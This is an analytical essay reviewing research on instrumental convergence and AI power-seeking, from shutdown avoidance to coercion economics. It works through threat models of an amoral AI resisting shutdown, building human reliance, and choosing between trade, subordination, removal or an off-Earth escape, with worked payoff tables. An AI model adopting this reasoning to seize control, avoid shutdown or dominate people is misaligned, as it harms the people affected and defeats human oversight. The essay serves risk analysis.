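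Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. He replaces the robot's off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states in which the robot counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has nine states and the rewards are again independent random numbers, a very patient robot will choose it over the office and garden about 82 percent of the time (nine chances in eleven). If the counting argument is sound, then, we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. We could avoid this conclusion by saying that a sensible robot would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but we would then give up the assumption that made shutdown look unattractive, which is that each state has its own separate chance of being the best.

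This seems a serious problem for any exact figure, including the 65 percent above, because the figure depends on how finely the modeler divides up the world. Turner and colleagues could fairly answer that real shutdown rules out more options than an arbitrary label does. But then their argument depends on facts about what the robot could do with its freedom, and the number of states is only a rough proxy for those facts.

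Thorstad's remaining objection is to swapping the rewards. Suppose a robot prefers being off to anything else. Most ways of swapping its rewards would make it prefer to stay on, but the robot acts on the rewards it has. The swapped versions matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead. Thorstad compares this to a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If someone values helping at 1 and robbing at −100, their upbringing is part of the reason those values aren't reversed. A machine's training would likewise influence which rewards it has.

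### When one position gives more power than another

Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the idea while assuming less. In this model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow gives it a *lottery*, which is a probability for every outcome. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

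A *random agent*, in Tarsney's sense, maximizes expected utility, and its utilities come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution favors no outcome over any other, it rules out no pattern of preferences, and it gives zero probability to complete indifference. Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Faced with two positions, a random agent might be at least as likely to choose the more powerful one, or strictly more likely, or practically certain to. Which of these holds depends on what "more powerful" means:

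| How position A compares with position B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others besides | Chooses A more often than B |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Practically always chooses A |
| A offers everything B does and more, after some outcomes swap places | Chooses A at least as often as B, sometimes exactly as often |
| A extends B's range in every direction, after some outcomes swap places | Chooses A more often than B |

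Any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will prefer position A to position B if A extends its range of lotteries in every direction. A then offers every lottery close to the best one in B, including one that moves a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. This result doesn't depend on swapping outcomes, and Dreamland doesn't undermine it.

Survival usually fits the pattern. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available, which is whatever the world does without it, and an agent that survives could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. General-purpose resources such as money and energy come close to expanding an agent's options in every direction, though Tarsney admits this involves a good deal of idealization.

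The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that this is trivial. He points out that if power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, it is valuable only in the way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney answers that an agent that strictly prefers more power will also give up something for it, or run some risk. The results don't establish how much it would give up or risk.

A bigger limitation is that real choices are rarely so clear-cut. Most options make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all options and still predict what a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any outcome, leaving a 50–50 chance of the other two. In the other, it can pick a favorite, which then has a probability of 3/5, while the remaining two have 1/5 each. An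 agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 from eliminating and 4/5 from picking a favorite. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets 1/2 from eliminating and 3/5 from picking. Neither position gives both agents more power, and without knowing something about an agent's goals, one can't even say which position it is more likely to choose.

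The difficulty shrinks as an agent gets close to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer can do better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining something close to absolute power. Even they may hold back if their prospects are already excellent or if trying would mean giving up a great deal. The argument may be of very little predictive use in a world like today's, where the most powerful people and states can't come close to absolute power and trying for more is dangerous.

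### Having power and going after it

Gallow is more skeptical in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve a lot, but Gallow won't try to become one because the money isn't worth the effort. The same reasoning applies to Sia, a hypothetical superintelligence. If all Sia wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for Sia to accumulate resources first, because that would delay the milk.

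Gallow then draws Sia's desires at random. The value Sia places on each possible world is drawn independently of the others, with the same average for every world and equal chances of falling above or below that average by any given amount. In any one-off decision, Sia is therefore exactly as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse, even if A is seizing power and B is dancing.

With three or more options, some do become likelier than others. If the random desires follow a normal distribution, Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. A gamble averages over several worlds, so its expected utility is usually middling, whereas a sure thing is more often extremely good or extremely bad, and an option has to be extremely good to come out on top. Gallow measures how little an option $A$ leaves to chance by

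$$\lVert P_A\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if Sia chooses $A$. The measure is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin flip and 0.5 for four equally likely results. A bid for power might well score low, because so much depends on how people respond to it.

When Sia has a series of decisions to make, it also tends to keep its desires as they are and to make moves that leave it more choices later. But Gallow denies that having more choices is the same as having more power, or even as staying alive. Suppose, for example, that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. More plans begin with a round of roulette than with the safe option, so a Sia with random desires will probably pull the trigger.

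After Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* online, one reader replied that an agent can be equally likely to prefer any complete plan to any other and still be more likely to make some first moves than others. The robot in the lobby can switch off, stay in the office, or go on to the garden. If it is very patient, it is equally likely to prefer any one of these plans to any other. But two of the three start with walking into the office, so it walks in two times out of three. Similarly, Sia could be indifferent on average between a million small changes to the world and one improvement in technology followed by 999,999 larger changes, and still be very likely to begin by improving its technology. Gallow had said earlier in the exchange that more plans begin with a move towards power, but that such plans also leave more to chance, and that it was hard to say which effect was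 stronger. The reader designed the technology example to exclude both effects.

I think the reader is right about the kind of power at issue. Getting more money or better tools is typically a first move in many different plans, and we miss this if we compare complete plans in pairs. But Gallow's comparison with becoming a billionaire still holds, because the drawbacks of a useful first move may outweigh its benefits.

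Clark replies differently about survival. An early shutdown lowers an agent's chance of success, as it does for Russell's coffee robot, and we can see this without drawing goals at random. Clark concedes that this shows the agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown, but not how strong the incentive is. Whether it is strong enough to make the agent attack the people who could shut it down depends on the agent's other options for dealing with them.

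There is less agreement about the drive to keep one's goals, which Gallow finds the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that rationality doesn't require it. An agent that gives up the goal of making paperclips no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but it seems to matter little for predicting what a goal-directed agent will do. A paperclip maximizer judges every action, including changing its own goal, by how many paperclips will result.

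### More power than what?

To say that power "promotes" almost any goal leaves something out, according to Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The obvious reading is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. But more likely than what? "Than doing nothing" won't do. Suppose an applicant is certain to get a job unless he contacts the university. Doing nothing is then the one thing that gets him the job, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin's solution is to treat promotion as a comparison between two actions. Doing $A$ rather than $B$ promotes a goal $G$ if

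$$P(G \mid A) > P(G \mid B)$$

How alarming it is that an agent has a reason to do something can depend on the alternative. Whatever a man wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison, but this endangers his neighbors only if those are his only options. Likewise, almost any agent has a reason to acquire enormous resources rather than none at all, but it will rarely have to choose between the two, and Sharadin suggests that a basic income for AI agents would keep them from facing that choice. The worrying claim is that almost any agent has a reason to acquire enormous resources rather than moderate ones. Sharadin thinks this is plainly false, since someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

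Sharadin gives two replies to the objection that open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, give an agent reason to seek vast resources. The first is that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. The second is that even if having vast resources is better than having moderate ones, *trying* to get them is harder and can go wrong in worse ways, so an agent might calculate more digits by seeking only moderate resources.

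The demand for a comparison is clearly right, and it applies to control over others as much as to resources. The gum example is weaker than it seems, because an agent that maximizes its chance of getting gum would still have some use for extra money in case the price had gone up or the store was shut. Even a tiny improvement in its chances is reason enough to take the money if doing so requires no sacrifice. The agent doesn't seek a fortune, because that would take years and its goal is to have gum now. The difficulty of getting resources therefore supports Sharadin's conclusion better than the claim that they would be useless.

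### An agent without scruples

Thorstad uses the example of a bank robbery to show that people don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

All three considerations are moral, so an amoral agent would give them no weight. The example rules out getting caught, so nothing in it would stop such an agent from taking the money unless it had something more useful to do. Thorstad's answer to a story of Stuart Russell's also relies on a moral consideration. In the story, a superintelligence gives everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster. Thorstad put the idea to the language model GPT-4o, which refused, saying that the aim was to save lives and relieve suffering. An amoral agent might also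 reject the plan, but only because it would be difficult or because people would fight back. Thorstad says that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires agents that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, and an amoral agent would give it weight only where it affected the agent's own goals.

The parts of Thorstad's argument about the downsides of seeking power still hold for an amoral agent, because it still has something to lose. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of reaching its goal without the bank's money and a 95 percent chance with it, and would certainly fail if the police caught it. Robbing the bank is worthwhile only if the chance of getting away with it is above about 95 percent (0.90 divided by 0.95). If the agent's chances were 10 percent without the money and 50 percent with it, the robbery would be worthwhile at any chance of escape above 20 percent. The more the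 money would improve an agent's chances relative to what they already are, the more risk it has reason to take.

Scruples make the most difference when a great deal of power is at stake. Someone who cares about other people has a much stronger reason not to take over a country than not to rob a bank, because a takeover hurts far more people. An amoral agent is deterred only by effort, risk and resistance. If those stay low, it will keep seeking power until more power no longer helps with its goal. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is most plausible in this case, which requires an agent that is both very capable and hard to stop.

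Designers might give an amoral agent a plain dislike of gaining power, which would restrain it much as a moral scruple would. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so this possibility doesn't reverse the general tendency to seek power. The dislike would have to come from deliberate training.

Thorstad is also right that real goals aren't chosen at random, but this isn't very reassuring about amoral agents. A company might train an agent to deliver one parcel by noon, and that agent would have little use for power. The same company might train another to increase its profits. More money and influence would nearly always help that agent, and no amount of profit would complete its goal. It could easily want power more than an agent with random goals would, since a random goal might be one that power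 hinders.

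## When seeking power means controlling other agents

An agent that maximizes a company's profits can gain power without controlling anyone, for instance by designing a better pump. It has a reason to seek power over people only if what they do affects the company's profits and it can affect what they do. Both conditions hold for almost any agent that works among people. But an agent can affect what someone does just by sending her a job advertisement, so it would need further reasons to dominate her.

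### An incentive to influence someone's choice

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact test for when an agent could have reason to influence something. It represents the agent's situation as a diagram of the agent's decision, its utility and other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram allows an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the utility.

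The AI agent's offer of double pay affects whether Rosa, the pump technician at the chemical plant, works nights. That affects whether the pumps run, and so how much the plant produces. Her choice lies on the path from the offer to the plant's output, so the agent can have an incentive to control it.

The underlying definition isolates the part of a decision's effect that passes through her choice. Call her choice $X$. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility the agent gets if it follows its best policy, except that $X$ takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent knows when it decides,

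$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

Suppose the agent's best option is double pay, and $d$ is to offer nothing. Now suppose the double pay stays in place, but Rosa chooses as she would have without it. She goes home at five, the pumps break down and output falls. The two expectations differ, so the agent has the incentive.

An agent could also benefit from controlling something it cannot affect. The plant might run better in cool weather, but the agent's decisions have no effect on the weather. Everitt and colleagues say that such a variable has value of control but no instrumental control incentive.

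A system that recommends posts to get clicks can gain by changing the user's opinions, because those opinions influence later clicks. For instance, emotional users may be easier to predict, which would give the system a reason to show posts that stir up strong feelings. Designers can remove this incentive by scoring the system on predicted clicks rather than actual clicks, using a separate model of what the user originally liked. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the system gains nothing when they do.

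### Why influence is less than domination

An instrumental control incentive on Rosa's choice doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to dominate her. The diagram has the same path through her choice whether the agent pays her, threatens her, forges a message from her boss or buys her a better wrench, and it doesn't show which of these works best. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives, and the decision to dominate someone depends on that comparison.

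Domination also involves controlling whether Rosa can refuse. The agent can have an incentive to do this too, since a technician who can't refuse is more likely to work nights. But if she will happily work nights for a price the agent can easily afford, taking away her ability to refuse gains it very little. Trying might even leave it worse off, if she quits or calls the police.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) helps to identify what such an agent intends. Under its proposed definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he could get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed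 anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

A threat against Rosa illustrates this. The agent threatens her only as a means of getting her to work nights, so it would have no use for the threat if she were going to do that anyway. An agent that wanted domination for its own sake would keep threatening her after she volunteered. Poisoning her well by accident differs from both cases, because the agent would gain nothing by making sure it happened.

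People can also matter to an agent that has no use for their work, because they might switch it off, as in Clark's argument about survival. The diagram then includes a path through their decision to switch it off, but again doesn't show whether the agent should hide, persuade them that it is harmless, or take away the switch.

### How influence can grow into control

Influence can come close to domination without any threat. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) studies an AI that can only give advice. This is less safe than it sounds, because people who are free to ignore the advice may come to follow it without checking. For example, someone who finds an AI's driving directions reliable may stop checking them and, after a year of following them turn by turn, be unable to find the way alone.

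Oberman models this with a number $\varepsilon$, the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice. It changes from one round to the next by

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

where $\eta$ is how strongly a message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and reliance never fades, a person who starts by following none of the advice follows about 65 percent of it after ten rounds.

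Oberman measures the person's power by what she can still guarantee for herself whatever the advisor says. This quantifies Pettit's idea of freedom. If the advisor can recommend anything she could have done on her own, more reliance never increases that guarantee and usually lowers it. Building reliance can mean giving a less useful answer now to gain more influence later, so it benefits the advisor only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the advisor's best policy is to build reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. Wiping the advisor's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance.

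The model leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, such as a driver who is told to make an odd turn and infers that there is traffic ahead, so it makes advice look more disempowering than it often is. Still, the result shows that a goal that gives an agent no reason to make someone dependent in a short job can give it a good reason to do so in a long one.

### Do agents with unrelated goals get in each other's way?

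Two agents can want compatible things and still come into conflict. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, each has a reason to keep energy from the other.

Experiments can partly answer how often this happens among agents with unrelated goals. In one series of simulations, researchers put two programs, a "human" and an "AI", on a three-by-three grid. Each could move or stay still, and they could share a square. The researchers drew a pair of goals at random and let the human learn the best way to pursue its own while the AI moved randomly. Then they froze the human's behavior and let the AI learn the best response. This models an AI that learns so much faster than people that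 their behavior seems fixed.

They repeated this for many pairs of goals and computed each program's POWER, its average success over possible goals, for all 81 combinations of positions. When the two always had the same goal, their POWERs were identical. The human had slightly more POWER with the AI in the center and itself in a corner than with the positions reversed (0.921 against 0.914), because the AI made better use of the freedom the center gave.

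When the goals were unrelated, the human did best in the center with the AI stuck in a corner. The correlation between the two programs' POWERs fell to about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. The researchers call this *instrumental misalignment by default*. To bring the POWER correlation up to zero, they had to give the programs goals with a correlation of about 0.2.

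The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. The human was worse off when the AI had more options, but the AI gained almost nothing from confining the human. This counts against the view that a power-seeking agent will want to control others, even though the negative correlation seems to support it.

That changed in a larger maze of 31 squares when the researchers stopped the programs from sharing a square. Short-sighted programs then both benefited from keeping out of each other's way, which made their POWERs less opposed. A far-sighted AI, however, had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as the researchers made the AI more patient. The option to block the human was valuable to the AI even though using it would require the AI to stand at the mouth of the corridor.

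It is doubtful how much this result applies to indifferent agents, because the researchers gave each program a separate random reward for every combination of the two positions. The AI's reward therefore depended on the human's position as well as its own, so it had something to gain from moving the human around. If each program's reward had depended only on its own position, and the two could share squares, neither could have helped or hindered the other. The simulations show that competition can arise between agents with unrelated goals, but they can't show how common it is.

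### Power in games

A theorem about games makes the idea of competition for power more precise. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* defines a player's POWER as the best expected reward it could get given how everyone else is playing, averaged over the goals it might have. In a *constant-sum* game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their POWERs add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only in a *Nash equilibrium*, where every player is already doing the best it can against the others.

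Suppose Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar if they match, and Ben wins it if they don't. If both always show heads, Ann has a POWER of 1 because she is winning, and Ben also has a POWER of 1 because he could win by switching to tails. The total is 2, though there is only one dollar. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 50 cents, and the total falls to 1. Once players stop making mistakes that others can exploit, one player can gain power only if another loses it.

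A commenter found this rather obvious, since playing better in such a game leaves less for everyone else. Turner replied that he had first expected the total to be constant however people played. The theorem can't show that AI agents and humans will compete, because it assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards would all have the maximum possible POWER, and leaves for later work the cases between identical and opposed rewards, which include most dealings between people.

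### What joint work changes

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that can produce more together than alone, which neither the grids nor the constant-sum games allow. The agents can work separately or form an assembly line. The line produces more because its members specialize, but any one of them can halt it. Joint work therefore makes everyone better off and gives each some power over the rest.

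Li and Dennis measure one agent's power over another by how much the other would lose if the first acted against it for a single step. By this measure, an agent has no power over you if every action it could take makes you lose 10, because its choice makes no difference to you. In one of their games, cooperating earns a player 3 if the partner also cooperates and nothing if the partner attacks, while playing safe earns 2 either way. A player that cares only about its expected reward should cooperate as long as the chance of an attack is below one in three.

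An amoral agent in this position may well want to limit its partner's power over it, but it has alternatives to dominating the partner. It can accept the risk, find a second partner, or work alone and earn a little less. Domination would be attractive only if it prevented attacks without ruining the gains from working together.

### When taking control is the rational choice

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that people too often go straight from "power would be useful" to "the AI will try to take it". For the second to follow, three sets of conditions have to hold:

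- *Agency.* The AI makes plans, acts on them consistently and actually considers plans for seizing power.
- *Motivation.* It cares about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain the power and then use it.
- *Incentives.* Its best plan for seizing power looks better to it than its best plan for doing anything else.

Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet most of the first two, because a good artificial employee would need to. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into more computers, but one with five years to grow a company does. Grace is less sure that useful agents will be so consistent. A system could plan well, forecast sales and generally behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without seizing every opportunity to increase its profits.

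The incentive condition depends on how much the AI wants the power, how much it dislikes what it must do to get it, how bad failure would be and how satisfied it already is. Carlsmith's example is an employee who thinks of stealing $10 million from her company and going on the run, with even odds of getting away with it. Suppose she values her present life at 50, getting away at 90 and getting caught at 0. Without scruples, she should steal if her chance of success is above 56 percent (50 divided by 90). If she dislikes lying and stealing enough to subtract 20 whether or not she is caught, she needs a chance above 78 percent. At even odds she stays honest either way, but she is much closer to stealing if she has no scruples.

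If an AI could take over the world easily and in many different ways, most of this calculation would no longer matter. It wouldn't have to worry about failure, and it could probably find a method that avoided anything it disliked doing. Even a slight use for the power would then give it enough reason to take over, unless its best alternative was better. Carlsmith thinks such an easy takeover is disturbingly plausible if AI improves very fast, but far from certain, because other capable AI systems would probably be around to prevent it.

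An AI that meets all three conditions still might not subordinate anyone, since it could just copy itself to a computer nobody watches and stay there. How it treats people depends on how well each option serves its goals.

### Comparing the four options

Suppose the agent in the chemical plant needs a year's worth of repairs, which Rosa and her colleagues could do. The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works, and they are in units of whatever the agent values.

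| Option | Value of the work | Costs | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 100 | 40 for wages | 60 |
| Subordinate, with expensive checks | 80 | 15 for verification, 10 from bad feedback | 55, before the cost of seizing control |
| Subordinate, with cheap checks | 80 | 3 for verification, 2 from bad feedback, plus the cost and risk of seizing control | 60.5 |
| Remove and replace | 100 | 30 for robots, 5 for removal | 65 |
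| Leave alone, without repairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Assuming people work less well when forced, forced work is worth less to the agent than paid work. The agent saves the technicians' wages but must check whether they did the repairs (the *verification cost*). It also loses accurate information when they stop telling it the truth about the pumps (the *feedback cost*). When checking is difficult enough, the agent does better by trading with the technicians than by subordinating them, even if seizing control would take no resources and carry no risk.

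Better surveillance might reduce the two costs to 3 and 2, so that forced labor is worth 75. But the agent has to gain control first. Say the attempt costs 5, succeeds nine times out of ten and loses the agent another 20 if it fails. The expected value is then

$$0.9 \times (80 - 3 - 2) - 5 - 0.1 \times 20 = 60.5$$

This is barely better than trade. If the chance of success were 89 percent, it would be slightly worse.

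The best option in the table is to replace the technicians with robots. People who hope that self-interest will restrain a powerful AI often point out that it is hard to get good work out of people by force. That gives the agent a reason not to subordinate the technicians, but not necessarily a reason to trade with them. If checking on the technicians is expensive, subordination is worth 55 at most, while trade is still worth 60 and removal 65. The agent trades only if wages cost less than robots and removal together. Making people harder to control can therefore leave them worse off, if the agent responds by getting rid of them.

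But the table favors removal by assuming that it always works. If removal has the same one-in-ten chance of failure and the same loss of 20, and the agent buys the robots only after a success, the value of removal drops to 56, below that of trade. The agent would then subordinate the technicians if checks were cheap and pay them if checks were expensive. So people are safest when they are hard to supervise by force and dangerous to attack, and when their work is cheap compared with a machine's.

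Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, compares similar options for a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which humans own. If nobody can punish it or escape from it, it can take everything at once or tax people and leave them enough to keep producing. Taking everything is worth $S$ now and only $s$ in each later period, because people stop making much zinc. Taxing is worth $T$ in every period. If the AI values the next period at a fraction $\delta$ of this one, it prefers taxing when

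$$\delta \geq \frac{S - T}{S - s}$$

With $S$ at 100, $T$ at 40 and $s$ at 10, the AI has to value the next period at least two-thirds as much as this one. Thompson expects a machine that can back itself up to be more patient than that, and so to rule as a "rational autocrat". The same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, health care and education if these increased the slaves' output.

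Thompson assumes that taxing yields more than trading in every period, which holds only if forcing people takes few resources. The model also has no option to replace humans. Suppose machines cost 100 to build and produce a net 60 per period, while taxing people yields 40. An AI that values the next period at more than 80 percent of this one does better by building the machines. If it needs the humans' mines or power stations for them, the patience that kept it from plundering people becomes a reason to remove them. Thompson answers that humans would still be worth keeping for simple work because the AI's computing power has better uses. That answer holds as long as supporting humans takes fewer resources than building simpler machines to do the same jobs.

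Others draw the harsher conclusion that a much stronger AI wouldn't trade with people any more than people trade with ants. Grace (2023) sums up the reasoning as "Why negotiate when you can steal?" and thinks it is broadly wrong. In the example above, at least, the agent sometimes negotiates when it could steal, because stealing has drawbacks too.

### Leaving others alone

An agent can replace people without removing them. If it could put its robots on another site for an extra cost of 5, it would do as well as it would by removing people, and Rosa could keep her job at the old plant. Leaving others alone is attractive when they have nothing the agent needs and can't easily stop the agent.

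Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, applies this idea on a much larger scale. In arguments about AI takeover, a machine usually must either accept human control or fight it. Potapov adds a third option, cooperating with humans while gradually building an industry in space that no longer depends on them. Machines don't need air or mild temperatures, and space has far more energy and material than Earth. Mars, for example, has carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, as well as rock that machines could mine for metals.

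The early stages would depend on Earth for precision parts and specialized tools. A fight then could cut the machines off from the factories they need, so it would harm them most when they have the most reason to fear a shutdown. As the machines learn to make more for themselves, humans have fewer ways to switch them off, and the machines gain less by attacking. An amoral agent could follow this plan without caring what happens to anyone on Earth.

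Potapov argues informally, without a full model, and claims only that an early violent takeover is less likely to be the best strategy. The plan would take decades or even a century, so it suits a patient agent. An agent that needs results next year, or one that could already take over Earth easily, has less reason to wait. Moving to Mars would also make humans less of a threat to an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, but the agent would still have a use for Earth's metal.

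## The costs of checking coerced agents and learning from them

The AI agent at the chemical plant can threaten Rosa until she turns up for the night shift. But it can't tell from her attendance whether she tightened every bolt, or whether she noticed a crack in a pump casing and kept quiet about it. Checking the bolts is a verification cost, and not hearing about the crack is a feedback cost. Economists have studied both costs for slave owners, employers and dictators, and some of their findings apply to machines.

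### Hidden effort

Economists call Rosa's case a *principal–agent problem*. The AI is the principal, who wants work done, and Rosa is the agent, who knows better than the AI how carefully she is doing it.

Suppose a careful repair lasts the month 90 percent of the time and a careless one 60 percent, and taking care costs Rosa $30 worth of trouble. When a pump fails, the AI can't tell carelessness from bad luck, so it could offer her a $100 bonus for every repair that lasts. Care then raises her expected bonus by $30, just enough to make up for the trouble. But the AI pays an average bonus of $90 for care that costs her $30, unless it can lower her regular salary to make up the difference.

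A $100 punishment for every failed repair would have the same effect on Rosa's effort, and it might cost the AI almost nothing. Even if she were careful, she would be punished one time in ten because of bad luck. Nobody would freely take a job on those terms, so the AI has to stop her from leaving.

Hidden effort therefore makes trade more expensive too, and it can make force look cheap, because a ruler who is free to punish severely can check less often. If the AI inspects a repair with probability $q$ and punishes carelessness with a penalty $F$, Rosa takes care as long as $qF$ is at least $30. The AI has to inspect 30 percent of her repairs if the penalty is $100, but only 1 percent if it is $3,000. An employer's worst penalty is usually dismissal, while an agent with nobody to stop it has no such limit. Errors in inspection still limit how severely it can usefully punish, because a worker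 who might lose everything over a mistake has good reason to run away or to break something first.

### When threats work and when rewards work better

*Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) argues that whether force is profitable depends on the job. When work mainly takes effort, like carrying rocks, an overseer can easily see who is working, and fear doesn't make workers worse at it. Fear does make people worse at work that mainly takes care, which is also harder for an overseer to judge, and a resentful worker can do expensive damage. On this account, an owner seeking profit would use pain and close supervision for the first kind of work and ordinary rewards for the second.

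The silver mines of Potosí, in colonial Bolivia, fit this pattern. The unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pickmen at the seam were all free. Owners in the Colombian Chocó freed their slave miners at high rates, which also fits the pattern because those miners separated precious metal from loose gravel, a task that takes more care than effort.

Sabotage matters more when the worker handles valuable things. Fenoaltea estimates that a slave in the American South in 1860 worked with about $200 of property he could easily ruin out of malice, a quarter of an average slave's price. A slave on a Roman vineyard tended improvements to the land worth about five times his own price, so his owner had much more to lose from making an enemy of him.

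Checking is hardest when the worker makes decisions. Temin (2001), in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, gives the example of the *vilicus*, a slave who managed an estate. An owner could see whether a field hand was working and punish him on the spot if he wasn't, but a *vilicus* could blame any poor result on bad luck. An owner who beat him for it could expect him to cause more poor results and blame those on luck too. If he shared in the gains from good years, he would work to produce them.

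Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *Slavery and information*, tests this idea on Rome and the Atlantic world. Slaves whose owners had trouble judging their work were more likely to gain their freedom, as we would expect if owners used freedom as a reward. But such slaves may also have found it easier to earn the money to buy their freedom, so the pattern doesn't by itself show why owners freed them.

A *vilicus* who hoped for his freedom was still dominated, like the slave with the kindly master. An amoral agent that found Rosa's work hard to check would have a reason to treat her well, but it could do so and keep the power to mistreat her.

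The claim about fear may not hold for machines, because it rests on human nerves, and a program needn't get clumsy when threatened. The other two difficulties could still arise. A subordinate machine with goals of its own might sabotage its work, and its master might be unable to tell its failures from bad luck.

### Guns, wages and somewhere else to go

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) model an employer who can use both wages and force. They call force "guns", a term that also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favor the employer. The employer chooses an amount of guns $g$ and offers the worker a contract with a wage if a project succeeds and a punishment if it fails. If the worker runs away, she gets her *outside option* $\bar u$, the value of the best life she could have elsewhere, minus $g$, the harm the guns do her as she leaves.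 If she stays, she chooses an effort level $a$, which is also the probability that the project succeeds, and this effort lowers her payoff by $c(a)$.

The cheapest contract pays her nothing when the project fails and doesn't punish her when it succeeds. To get effort $a$ from her and keep her from running, the employer has to pay this wage after a success:

$$w = (1-a)\,c'(a) + c(a) + \bar u - g$$

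Here $c'(a)$ is her marginal cost of effort. Each extra unit of guns lowers the wage by one unit. The employer pays the wage only when the project succeeds, so a unit of guns saves him $a$ on average, and he keeps adding guns until the next unit costs him that much. An employer who wants more effort expects to pay the wage more often, so each unit of guns saves him more, and force and effort rise together.

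It also explains why workers with better outside options face less force. The employer has to offer such a worker more to stay, which makes high effort less profitable for him. He settles for less effort and pays the wage less often, so he has less to gain from using guns to push it down.

As a numerical example, suppose a success is worth 30 to the employer, guns cost him $g^2/20$, and the worker's disutility from effort is $-10\ln(1-a) - 10a$, which rises without limit as success becomes certain.

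| | Guns | Chance of success | Wage after success | Employer's profit | Worker's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option 0, guns impossible | 0 | 66% | 10.7 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Outside option 0, guns possible | 7.1 | 71% | 5.3 | 15.0 | −7.1 |
| Outside option 10, guns possible | 6.2 | 62% | 13.5 | 8.3 | 3.8 |

Guns make the employer better off by 2.3 and the worker worse off by 7.1. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that in their model force always lowers the total welfare of the two. That loss would restrain a benevolent employer but not an amoral one. Raising the worker's outside option by 10 makes her better off by 10.9, because the employer also uses fewer guns.

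The employer in the model uses force even though he can't see effort at all, because the first few guns cost him next to nothing. This weakens the hope that hidden effort will protect people from an amoral AI. The employer might use no force if using any carried a fixed downside, such as the risk of breaking the law. He would then be more likely to stay peaceful when that downside is large, when the output is worth less to him, or when the worker has good alternatives.

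Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if the employer could see effort and dictate it, the amount of force would no longer depend on the worker's outside option. Each unit of guns would save a full unit of pay whether or not the worker succeeded. In the last row of the table, guns would rise from 6.2 to 10 and the worker's welfare would fall from 3.8 to 0. An AI with a camera in every workshop would be in nearly the same position as this employer. Better surveillance would therefore reduce the AI's verification costs and also give it a reason to use more force.

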